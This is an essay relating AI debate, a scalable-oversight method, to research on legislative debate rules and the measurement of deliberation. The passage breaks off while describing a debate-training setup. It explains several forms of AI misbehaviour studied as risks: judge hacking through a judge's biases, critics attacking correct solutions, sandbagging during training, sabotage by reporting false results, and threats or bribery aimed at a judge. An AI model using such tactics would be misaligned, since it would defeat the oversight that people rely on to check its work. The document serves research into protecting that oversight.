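# Lessons from legislative procedure research for designing AI debate protocols

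## How AI debate works and what rules govern legislative debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to check work that is too long or difficult for a human to check unaided.

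An AI debate needs rules on who speaks first, how long a turn lasts, whether anyone may interrupt and who decides at the end. Researchers call the full set of rules a protocol. Legislatures have had to settle the same matters, and political scientists have studied the results. *The politics of legislative debate*, for instance, compares the rules on who gets to speak in 33 democracies. That experience may help people who design AI debates, depending on how alike the two activities are.

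### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the method as a game with five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. (The two may agree.)
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

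Developers would train the agents by self-play, in which the system debates itself many times and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step two without running the rest of the debate. That answer comes from a system trained against an opponent that challenged its answers.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Alaska was not the best answer. The exchange follows a single line of argument and leaves out almost everything else one could say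 about either place. If both players are strong and each chose its best line, the result is evidence about all the lines they did not take.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, honesty should be the best strategy for both agents at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

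The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The argument treats the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone on a question q, the program can settle only the problems it can compute directly, the class P. With one adviser who supplies evidence x, it can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some x the judge would accept. These questions form the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. With an opponent who may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round extends the formula in the same way. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the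 question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a number so large that the judge cannot count them. Bob disputes her figure, so Alice has to split it into one count for the lower half of the range and another for the upper half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If the original number is a hundred binary digits long, this takes about a hundred splits.

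All this assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge decides the last small step correctly. Irving and colleagues presented the argument as an analogy. Their one experiment was modest. Agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge, and debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

### Comparisons that show whether debate helps

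In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy, the method with which debate is usually compared. A single adviser argues to the judge for one answer, and a coin toss decides whether that answer is correct. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. When raters cannot tell true from false, such training teaches a model to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

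Their protocol shows how many decisions a real debate requires. The questions concerned science fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge could not see, a set-up called information asymmetry. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns, with 750 characters each. Up to 250 of a debater's characters could be quotations from the story, which the software certified as genuine. At each turn the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to go on, with a small points penalty for every extra round.

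Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between the two methods.

Debate can also be compared with direct answering, in which the judge gets no adviser. This baseline is harder to beat. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made both comparisons across nine tasks, with AI models in every role. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It beat direct answering when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it had little or no advantage on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline,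 since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the newest study with human judges, reports a more encouraging result for them than for AI judges. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.61% after it. Their accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this gain is not evidence that the benefit transfers.

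### What debate now has to support

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading protocol in its field but warns that a debate could grow too long for a person to follow. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit account of what debate would have to do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this paper's setting, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman agent to do its research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent runs in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, replaces a week or two of human labour and sends back something like a research paper.

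To call this safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well is mostly honest, with an error rate below some small bound.
3. The agent stays that honest in use, because training on debates continues.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines. Nobody knows how to guarantee that the agent is not holding back good arguments during training to avoid learning to use them. Obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find, would invalidate the second claim, as would consistent mistakes by the judges. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, but the agent learns to exploit a consistent bias.

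The rules of debate matter most for the second claim. For honest play to win, the turn order, the length limits and the judge's powers must all help it.

### One debate in the House of Commons

The House of Commons, the elected chamber of the UK Parliament, debates the general principles of a government bill at second reading. The minister in charge opens by moving "That the bill be now read a second time". Under Erskine May's *Second reading moved*, part of the standard handbook of parliamentary procedure, MPs may then discuss the bill's purpose and other ways of achieving it, but should not go into the details of its clauses or turn the debate into a general attack on the government. A major bill gets about six hours, according to the *Parliamentary Stages of a Government Bill Factsheet* (2015), though the European Communities Bill of 1972 took three days.

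According to UK Parliament's *Second reading (Commons)*, a minister opens the debate, the official Opposition's spokesperson responds, and MPs from other parties and the backbenches follow. The Opposition and then a minister make the closing speeches, so the government speaks both first and last.

Backbench MPs are not guaranteed a turn to speak. UK Parliament's *How to speak in a debate* advises them to write in advance to the Speaker, who presides over the House, and then to stand up every time a speech ends until the chair calls them or time runs out. The chair works from an unpublished list and has wide discretion. Under guidance that the Speaker and deputies of the House of Commons (2023) issued to MPs, the chair considers their expertise, their constituency interest and how often they have already spoken that session. The guidance also requires MPs who want to speak to attend the opening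 speeches, stay for at least two speeches after their own and come back for the closing ones. Those who leave early get lower priority next time.

Some MPs would prefer a published list of speakers in the order they will be called. The Commons Procedure Committee rejected the idea in February 2026, and its spokesman Lee Dillon gave the reasons in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 9th February 2026* (2026). Debate had felt flatter during the pandemic, when the House used such lists and also limited or banned interventions. Many legislatures that use lists also divide speaking time between the parties, which the Commons does not do. The committee was relying on testimony here, and the pandemic changed much else about the chamber.

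When many MPs want to speak, the chair can limit the length of backbench speeches and change the limit during the debate. An MP may interrupt a speech with a question or remark, called an intervention, only if the speaker agrees to give way. A remark called out without permission is an interjection. Under UK Parliament's *Time limits*, a speaker gains one minute for each of the first two interventions accepted, to make up for the lost time, but none for later ones.

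An MP who is speaking does not have to accept interventions. Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, once complained that a junior minister had refused every intervention for lack of time and then finished with two minutes left. According to the exchange on Lewis's website, the deputy speaker replied that the choice belonged to the person speaking.

The chair's other powers mostly concern manners. An MP must withdraw abusive language at once, and may accuse another member of deliberate falsehood only on a substantive motion, not during ordinary debate. Clapping is out of order, partly because MPs might come to judge a speech by the length of its applause. The House of Commons guidance does not require the chair to correct a false statistic.

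At the end of a debate, the Speaker puts the question, MPs shout "Aye" or "No", and the Speaker announces which side seems to have won. If anyone challenges the result, the House divides. Bells ring, MPs walk through one of two lobbies to register their votes, and four tellers, often party whips and drawn equally from the two sides, count the votes. Doorkeepers lock the entrances eight minutes after the Speaker first put the question, according to UK Parliament's *What happens in the Chamber when there's a vote*. MPs can vote without having taken part in the debate, and may be elsewhere on the estate when the bells start, according to a UK Parliament guide.

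A bill that loses at second reading can go no further in that session. This rarely happens to government bills. As of 2015, the last one defeated at this stage was the Shops Bill of 1986, on Sunday trading.

### Why compare them, and why one might not

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that the open questions about debate are largely questions about people, and named political science among the disciplines that could help. They expected debate to help a good judge reason better, but thought it might make a biased judge more biased, because the debaters would learn to appeal to the bias. To find out which kind of judge most people are, they proposed debates in which people play every part. They also suggested testing restrictions on how debaters may argue and panels of judges instead of a single judge.

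They had already tried a few such debates informally. In one, two experts, one of them lying, argued before a layperson about a question in theoretical computer science. The layperson had misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert never learned of the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate they let the judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. Two informal debates prove very little, but the fix was a change in the rules about who may speak and when, and legislatures have a lot of experience with such rules.

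Courts may be a better model than parliaments. A trial also puts two opposed sides before a human decision-maker, often with prison or a great deal of money at stake, and part of the stated purpose of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is to find the truth. Much of evidence law restricts what the two sides may do. Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. Other rules limit the use of statements made outside court, or stop lawyers from using a person's character to show that they acted in keeping with it. Designers of AI debates could copy these restrictions by training debaters to avoid certain arguments, or by having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the transcript. Parliamentary debates, which on this view are more political theatre than a search for truth, have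 far fewer restrictions on the content of arguments.

The voting record gives some support to the charge that legislative debate is theatre. If governments go for decades without losing a second reading, the speeches presumably do not decide the vote. They may still matter, since a government that expects to lose an argument can change its bill before the debate starts. "Theatre" also covers several differences between legislative and AI debate, which affect some rules more than others.

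AI debate and legislative debate have different audiences. In an AI debate, the debaters address a judge who reads their arguments and has no stake in either side. In the House of Commons, speakers formally address the chair, who does not decide the question. The members who vote on it may be in another building during the speeches, which cameras also broadcast to the public.

An MP's party also largely determines their side before the debate starts, and many bills have no correct answer. Most AI experiments assign sides in advance too, but they do so at random, and one of the two answers is known to be right. The 2018 game let agents choose their own answers. Kenton and colleagues tested a version in which one debater chose its answer. When that answer was wrong, judges accepted it less often than they accepted a wrong answer freely chosen by a lone consultant.

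MPs also meet repeatedly. The Speaker's Office keeps records of who has spoken, and an MP who is discourteous one week can lose a turn to speak the next. Irving and colleagues treated each AI debate as a separate game and argued that remembering earlier rounds would not change the best strategy, because the game is zero-sum.

The largest difference between legislative and AI debate may be that AI debaters are trained by reward. An MP who finds a gap in the rules uses it occasionally, and colleagues notice. An AI system that stumbles on an argument the judge wrongly favours will produce it more and more often, because the judge's verdicts shape its training. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors is called judge hacking. A rule on interruptions that works among MPs has therefore not been tested against debaters trained this way. Kenton and colleagues could not observe judge hacking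 because they did not train their debaters on the verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to the training case by testing whether debate helps a weaker judge assign better rewards to a stronger model's answers, with a critic that does not have to defend a falsehood.

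## How researchers measure the quality of a debate

Political scientists who study legislatures usually assess a debate by whether members give reasons, listen and treat each other with respect, while researchers who study AI debate assess it by whether the judge reaches the right answer. A rule can therefore improve a debate by one measure without improving it by the other. Findings about legislatures help the designer of an AI debate only if good conduct tends to lead to right answers, and the main legislative studies do not test whether it does.

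### The Discourse Quality Index

The dominant measure of the quality of parliamentary debate is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), introduced in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003). It is based on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle what they ought to do by giving and criticising reasons until the better argument prevails. Coders check a transcript for observable signs of most of the conditions Habermas set for such a discussion.

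Coders assess each speech separately and count an interruption as its own speech. They score only speeches that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the legislature should or should not do, so a clarifying question gets no score. They give each scored speech codes in seven categories.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech off. 1: neither happens. |
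| Level of justification | 0: no reason. 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand, or only an illustration. 2: one complete argument. 3: two or more. |
| Content of justification | 0: mentions the interests of a group or constituency. 1: neutral. 2a: appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number. 2b: appeals to the needs of the worst off. One speech can receive 0, 2a and 2b together. |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks. 1: no explicit remarks either way. 2: at least one positive remark. |
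| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes. |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them. 1: mentions and disparages them. 2: mentions them neutrally. 3: says they have value. |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position. 1: offers a compromise that belongs in some other debate. 2: offers a compromise that fits this one. |

Suppose coders are assessing an MP's speech in support of a bill that would set a 20 mph speed limit in towns. An opponent wants to exempt bus routes because journeys would take longer, and the MP replies without being interrupted.

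| The MP's words | What coders record |
|---|---|
| "I ask the House to pass this bill." | A demand, so they score the speech. |
| "In the first town to adopt the limit, road deaths halved, because a slower car can stop before it hits someone." | Justification 2: the argument links the limit to fewer deaths. |
| "Slower traffic is also quieter, so residents will sleep better." | Justification rises to 3, for a second complete argument. |
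| "The whole country will gain, and poor families on busy roads, who have campaigned so patiently, will gain most." | Content 0, 2a and 2b. Respect for groups 2. |
| "The Member opposite has made a reasonable request, and longer bus journeys are a real cost." | Respect for demands 2. Respect for counterarguments 3. |
| "I would accept an exemption for the main bus routes outside school hours." | Constructive politics 2. |

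Steenbergen and colleagues calculated a single score by adding up the level of justification, one point for any appeal to the common good, and respect for groups. The invented speech scores six out of six. Speeches in the real debate they used as their example, a House of Commons debate on women's issues in February 1998, averaged just under four.

That debate contained 56 speeches with a demand, and none offered a compromise. Some replies did not address the argument they were responding to. When the Conservative Robert Syms argued to Labour's Jane Griffiths that the position of women had improved over the past 20 years, Griffiths answered that there was no reason for complacency. The coders recorded that Griffiths had ignored the counterargument.

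Two of the index's inventors coded the debate independently and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. They agreed on only 73% of judgments about the level of justification. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals one when coders agree perfectly, was 0.62 for that category. Kappa was 0.56 for respect toward counterarguments, a category that both coders thought applied to only five speeches. Coders who had not designed the scheme might have agreed less often.

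### What Steiner and colleagues found in four countries

In *Deliberative Politics in Action*, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2004) applied the index to debates in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bächtiger and Lindell count 4,805 speeches in total, from a deliberately chosen mix of plenary and committee debates in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

Steiner and colleagues illustrate the ends of their scale with real examples. In the Swiss Council of States, René Rhinow withdrew a proposal on freedom of language out of respect for the objections of French speakers and asked for nothing in return. In a German debate on abortion, Claus Jäger interrupted another member to say, "You deserve a slap in the face for that!"

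The team compared five institutional features and one feature of the issue under debate. According to *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005), debate was better in systems where parties share power instead of competing for all of it, in presidential systems, in second chambers such as senates, behind closed doors, and on issues that did not divide members sharply. The improvement was mainly in how much respect speakers showed.

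These effect sizes come from Bächtiger and Wyss's (2013) review of the field, *Empirische Deliberationsforschung*. The favourable conditions in the table are power-sharing institutions, weak party discipline, a closed sitting and an issue that divides members only moderately.

| Share of speeches with | On average | Under the most favourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Complex justification | 39% | 54% |
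| An appeal to the common good | 15% | 28% |
| Explicit respect | 12% | 70% |
| A mediating proposal | 9% | 15% |

Bächtiger and Wyss call the differences between the parliaments themselves rather subtle, and say that no single condition determines the quality of debate. The effects add up when several conditions coincide. These figures therefore measure the combined effect and do not show what a designer would gain by copying one condition, such as closed doors.

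The 70% for explicit respect is also hard to reconcile with other figures from the same group of researchers. Bächtiger and Lindell report on closed Swiss committee debates about language policy. They chose these debates as a best case because nearly every condition was favourable. Complex justification appeared in 53% of the speeches, close to the figure in the table, but explicit respect appeared in only 26%. Even in the four sittings that independent coders judged closest to ideal deliberation, the share was 39%. The rise in respect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

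Closing a sitting to the public may improve some aspects of a debate and worsen others. Bächtiger and Beste (2017) report in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians* that public debates contain more justification and less respect than closed ones. They suggest that politicians in public want to appear reasonable but gain little from being polite to an opponent. The Swiss committees showed more justification and respect than the average debate, but they were also discussing a mild issue and had a tradition of power-sharing.

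All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody randomly assigned debates to open or closed rooms. Bächtiger and Wyss describe a later comparison that gives some reason to think the institutions themselves matter. When German party leaders lifted party discipline for a debate, which made the German system more like the Swiss one, members of the two parliaments showed the same level of respect, so national culture could not explain the usual difference between them. However, party leaders choose which debates to free from party discipline, and the review also found that government and centre parties scored higher than opposition and populist parties regardless of the institutions.

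Steiner and colleagues also asked whether better debate led to different decisions, using the German committee that mediates between the two chambers. Unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions usually followed high-quality debates. But the quality of debate had almost no effect on how far decisions favoured equality, the team's test of whether a decision was just in content.

### Evidence and intuition in the US Congress

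Hand coding limits a study to a few thousand speeches. In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) used software to study more than eight million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They wanted to place political language on a range from reasoning based on facts and data to reasoning based on feelings and personal interpretation.

The researchers began with two lists of keywords. According to the University of Graz, 49 words indicated evidence, such as "data", "findings" and "investigation", and 35 indicated intuition. Software then compared the words in each speech with the listed words by meaning. A speech could therefore count as evidence-based without using any of the 49 words, if its vocabulary was close to them in meaning.

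The language used in Congress has shifted from evidence towards intuition since the mid-1970s, PsyPost reports. Members now rely on intuition more than at any earlier time in the record, according to *When Congress moves from evidence to intuition*. This is a trend in vocabulary over nearly 150 years, and almost everything about Congress changed in that time, so we can't tell from it whether a particular rule caused the shift. The shift also doesn't mean that members lie more. Aroyehun and colleagues treat the two styles as different ideas of honesty, since many people call a speaker honest for sincerely saying what they believe, whether or not it is accurate.

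### A false speech can get full marks

Suppose road deaths had actually doubled in the town that the invented MP used as an example. Coders using the DQI would not change their codes, because the sentence still links a policy to a benefit. If the MP began the sentence with "The data show that", the software might well place the speech nearer the evidence end of the range.

Habermas's theory requires speakers to be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their index because coders cannot observe what a politician really thinks. They also acknowledged that the codes do not cover the substance of an argument, and suggested that coders keep notes on it. In the 2004 book, Steiner and colleagues conceded that agreement between coders does not prove that the index measures deliberation.

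*Deliberation in parliaments*, a review of the field, argues that a hypocrite can score well by defending a fixed position with appeals to consensus and the common good. It also points out that only the three respect categories correlated with one another as the theory predicted. Members often praised their opponents' arguments without changing their own positions. Bächtiger and Beste accept that no test can distinguish a sincere speaker from a skilled manipulator who has learned to speak the same way.

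Other researchers have scored how well Canadian politicians answer questions, or how much emotive language MPs use in the House of Commons. These scores don't measure accuracy either, since a direct answer in calm language can be false. But political scientists have a good reason to measure conduct, because they have no correct answer against which to check a vote on abortion or a language law.

### Judge accuracy and the agent score difference

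Most AI debate experiments have an answer key, so researchers can measure the judge's accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the right answer.

The judge's accuracy can still be a misleading measure of a protocol. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of OpenTrust, a protocol in which an AI adviser is free to pick any answer and the judge always accepts it. When the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of school mathematics questions, it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore make the judge more than 90% accurate, although the judge is not supervising anything. The score is high because the adviser happens to be truthful, and the protocol would do nothing to stop an untruthful one.

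Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. They run the protocol twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

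ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Suppose the judge believes an honest adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. These probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. With natural logarithms, the ASD is −0.22 − (−0.51) = 0.29, which means the adviser scores only slightly better by being honest. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero, and an AI trained under that protocol would have no incentive to tell the truth.

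In a simultaneous debate between two identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the AI under test is on. A judge who gives 0.8 to the true answer must therefore give 0.2 to the false one, and the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.39. The ASD and the judge's score are equivalent measures only in this case. They differ for consultancy, which is why Sudhir and colleagues think that earlier experiments compared debate and consultancy in the wrong way.

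Their own small experiment used 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and three stronger models from 2024 as debaters and consultants. Some of the debaters and consultants had a calculator. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values when a probability is zero. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so scores run from −2 to 2.

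Four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a modest lead over direct answering, which scored 1.24. The score for direct answering means that an AI rewarded for agreeing with an unaided judge would already have had a strong reason to give the true answer. A single one-sided argument, which stood in for ordinary training on human ratings, scored 1.23. Consultancy, where the judge could also question the consultant, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge.

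The researchers also checked whether the incentive persists as debaters improve. More persuasive debaters had a higher ASD in all four versions of debate, while consultancy showed no consistent pattern. These results are at most weak evidence because the researchers tested so few models.

### What a designer can conclude from each measure

Designers can learn from a DQI result that elected politicians behave differently in a certain setting. This gives them a reason to try a similar rule in AI debate and measure the judge's accuracy, but it isn't evidence that accuracy will rise. In the 2004 findings, institutions affected respect most, which may be the least relevant effect for AI debate. Bächtiger and Beste argue that a debate meant to establish facts needs strong justification and can manage with little respect. Rhinow's withdrawal was a model of good deliberation in the Council of States,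 but a debater who did the same in an AI debate would lose.

Using the index as a reward would be a mistake, because a debater trained on it would learn to say that the opposing argument has merit whichever answer it was defending. The index's category for ignored counterarguments could still be useful for checking transcripts, because a judge learns something when a debater fails to answer a specific objection.

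The trend in congressional language is even weaker evidence about how rules affect debate, since Aroyehun and colleagues did not compare debates under different rules. It does suggest an experiment in which debaters defend the same answers with and without evidence-related words, to test whether those words alone sway the judge.

Judge accuracy results apply to a particular judge, set of questions and group of debaters. If researchers assigned the debaters' sides, the results do not show which side the debaters would have chosen. The ASD comes closer to telling a developer, before training, whether a debater would do better by lying. But the AIs in these experiments lied because the researchers told them to, and an AI that had learned to deceive might be better at it. Both measures also require questions whose answers the researchers already know, while debate is meant for questions whose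 answers they do not know.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. A protocol that rewards honesty on 99 questions and lying on the hundredth would still have an excellent average. Sudhir and colleagues recommend also looking at a protocol's worst scores, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

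## Whom the speakers are trying to impress

Speakers adapt to whoever can reward them. In a legislature, that is usually voters or party leaders, and less often the opponents they are debating. In an AI debate, it is the judge, because training reinforces whatever wins the judge's verdict. The designer's choice of judge therefore shapes what the debaters learn to say.

### Speeches as messages to voters

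In June 2013 Wendy Davis, a state senator in Texas, spoke for 11 hours against a bill restricting abortion. That September Ted Cruz, a US senator, spoke for 21 hours against the health insurance law known as Obamacare. In *Legislative Speech* (2014), a summary of their research for the website of the American Journal of Political Science, the political scientists Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin say Davis and Cruz knew they would not change the outcome. But both became much better known, and Davis went on to run for governor.

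In *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate*, Proksch and Slapin argue that members of parliament use floor speeches mainly to tell voters, and colleagues in their own and other parties, where they stand, and seldom to persuade opponents. A parliament could make policy by secret vote, but speeches can inform constituents only if someone hears them. Speeches also let members explain what they would have preferred, whereas in a vote they can only support a bill, oppose it or abstain.

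If speeches are messages to voters, party leaders have a reason to control who gives them. In Proksch and Slapin's model, a leader can either speak or give the floor to a backbencher who may depart from the party line. How much a dissenting speech hurts the party depends on the electoral system. Leaders keep tight control of speaking time where people vote mainly for a party, as in Germany, because dissent blurs the party's message. Parties let dissenters speak where candidates need a personal reputation to win a seat, as in the UK.

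In 2011, German party leaders showed how much they value this control. The governing parties were divided over emergency loans to troubled eurozone economies, and their leaders refused to give the dissenters any speaking time. The president of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, let two of them speak anyway. According to AJPS, the party leaders all criticised the decision, and even leaders of parties that agreed with the dissenters expressed concern.

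Comparisons between parliaments fit the theory, though the parliaments differ in many other ways. Proksch's research project collected data on who spoke in the German, UK and European parliaments. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, party leaders were more likely to speak in Germany than in the UK, and dissidents were less likely to speak in Germany than in the UK or the European Parliament.

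A change of rules within one parliament is better evidence, because more of the background stays the same. Sorace (2021), in *European Parliament*, found that committee chairs, group leaders and other frontbenchers used to speak more often than backbenchers. Their advantage disappeared in later terms, after the parliament gave individual members more ways to take the floor, such as the one-minute speech, for which a member only has to catch the president's eye. The parliament also gained new member states during this period, so the rules may not explain the whole change.

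### What members say when parties do not choose the speakers

Viganò (2025), in *Geographical Representation on the Floor*, asks whether the rules on who gets to speak also change what people say. The study uses the Italian lower house because it has two sets of rules. For ordinary bills, parties control four fifths of the main speaking time and decide who uses it, but for bills that turn emergency government decrees into permanent law, all of that time goes directly to individual members. The two kinds of bill cover similar subjects, since Italian governments also use decrees for matters that are not really emergencies, such as prison reform.

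Viganò collected 27,499 speeches that 1,332 members gave between 2013 and 2022. Software searched them for the names of towns, motorways, rivers and other places, using a list of 8,795 entries. A speech counted as local if it mentioned a place in the region that had elected the speaker.

About 22% of speeches contained a local reference under open access, against 15% when parties allocated the time. Viganò compared each member's speeches under the two rules, controlling for bill subject and speech length. Open access raised the probability of a local reference by five percentage points, which is a large effect when only about one speech in seven contains one.

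Parliament tightened access for ordinary bills in the 1990s to save time and exempted decrees partly to discourage governments from using so many of them. Neither choice was meant to affect local speech. But bills were not assigned to the two rules at random. A decree bill must pass within 60 days, and the two kinds of debate may differ in other ways that Viganò could not measure.

The most useful result for AI debate is that open access increased local references about as much among members elected from closed party lists as among those who depend on a personal following. Closed-list voters choose a party and cannot favour a particular candidate, so the effect should have been weaker there if members mentioned their home towns to win votes. Even members who never voted against their party made more local references under open access.

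Viganò offers two explanations, which the data can't separate. Party leaders may choose different speakers from those who would volunteer. For example, a member from a town with high unemployment may want to speak about jobs, but the party sends its employment spokesperson. Alternatively, members who speak on the party's behalf may leave out local matters in the hope that their leaders will choose them again.

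Formal rules do not always determine who controls the floor. Viganò describes research from Chile, where backbenchers had less access to debates on bills even though the official rules were open, because parties enforced informal rules. In Italy the formal rules do seem to matter. *Rules and Speeches*, a study of the same Italian chamber between 2001 and 2006, found that under restrictive rules the leaders of governing parties limited the number of speeches and gave them to frontbenchers.

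The size of the audience may matter too. Osnabrügge, Hobolt and Rodon (2021) found more emotive language in high-profile House of Commons debates, such as Prime Minister's Questions, than in lower-profile ones. Ju Yeon Park found that members of the US Congress with less power over legislation grandstand more in hearings, meaning that they use them to send a political message instead of gathering information. These are correlations, like the finding that public sittings contain less respect than closed ones, and Prime Minister's Questions would probably be more heated than an ordinary debate even if nobody were watching.

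### The judge is the debater's audience

An AI debater has only its judge to impress, with no voters or party leader to please. The judge is both the audience and the decision-maker, so the argument that most impresses the judge wins, whether or not it is true.

An invented example shows how this can lead to judge hacking. Suppose an AI system solves half of its maths problems, and the judge accepts 80% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. It wins approval 60% of the time. If it learns enough mathematics to solve 60% of the problems, its approval rises to 64%. But if it instead learns a phrase that makes the judge accept 70% of wrong solutions, its approval rises to 75%, although it solves no more problems than before. The phrase also weakens the incentive to learn mathematics, because solving 60% of the problems would now add one percentage point of approval instead of four.

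*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribery or threats. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it.

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied judge hacking in recursive debates, which break a question into smaller ones. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a remedy. Such errors can be as ordinary as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one hears. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which tests whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage, notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring. It also points out that exposing a flaw in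 an argument helps only if the judge recognises the flaw.

Competitive debating suggests that people adapt to judges in the same way. A former tournament champion who has also run AI debate experiments describes debaters speaking very quickly, or misusing phrases such as "structural reasons", because judges reward it. In American policy debate, many speakers reach about 300 words a minute. This evidence is anecdotal, but tournaments are a useful comparison because the speakers want a judge's approval and have no voters to please.

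### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Two research teams reported in 2026 on training debaters with the judge's verdicts. Wells and colleagues trained an AI system both to propose solutions to maths problems and to criticise them, with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It attacked correct solutions with spurious, harshly worded criticisms, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

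Accuracy rose even as the judge got worse. This is probably because a correct solution, even with a poor chance of surviving, still had a better chance than a wrong one, so the system gained by getting the answer right. These were early results on fairly easy problems. Kenton and colleagues think the system could already solve most of them before training, and that this is why Wells's team limited how much it could reason.

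Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether debate reduces reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task well. Judge hacking is the form it takes when the reward comes from a judge. Their debates had four steps:

1. A solver works through a competition-level maths problem and gives an answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short case against it.
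3. A judge reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

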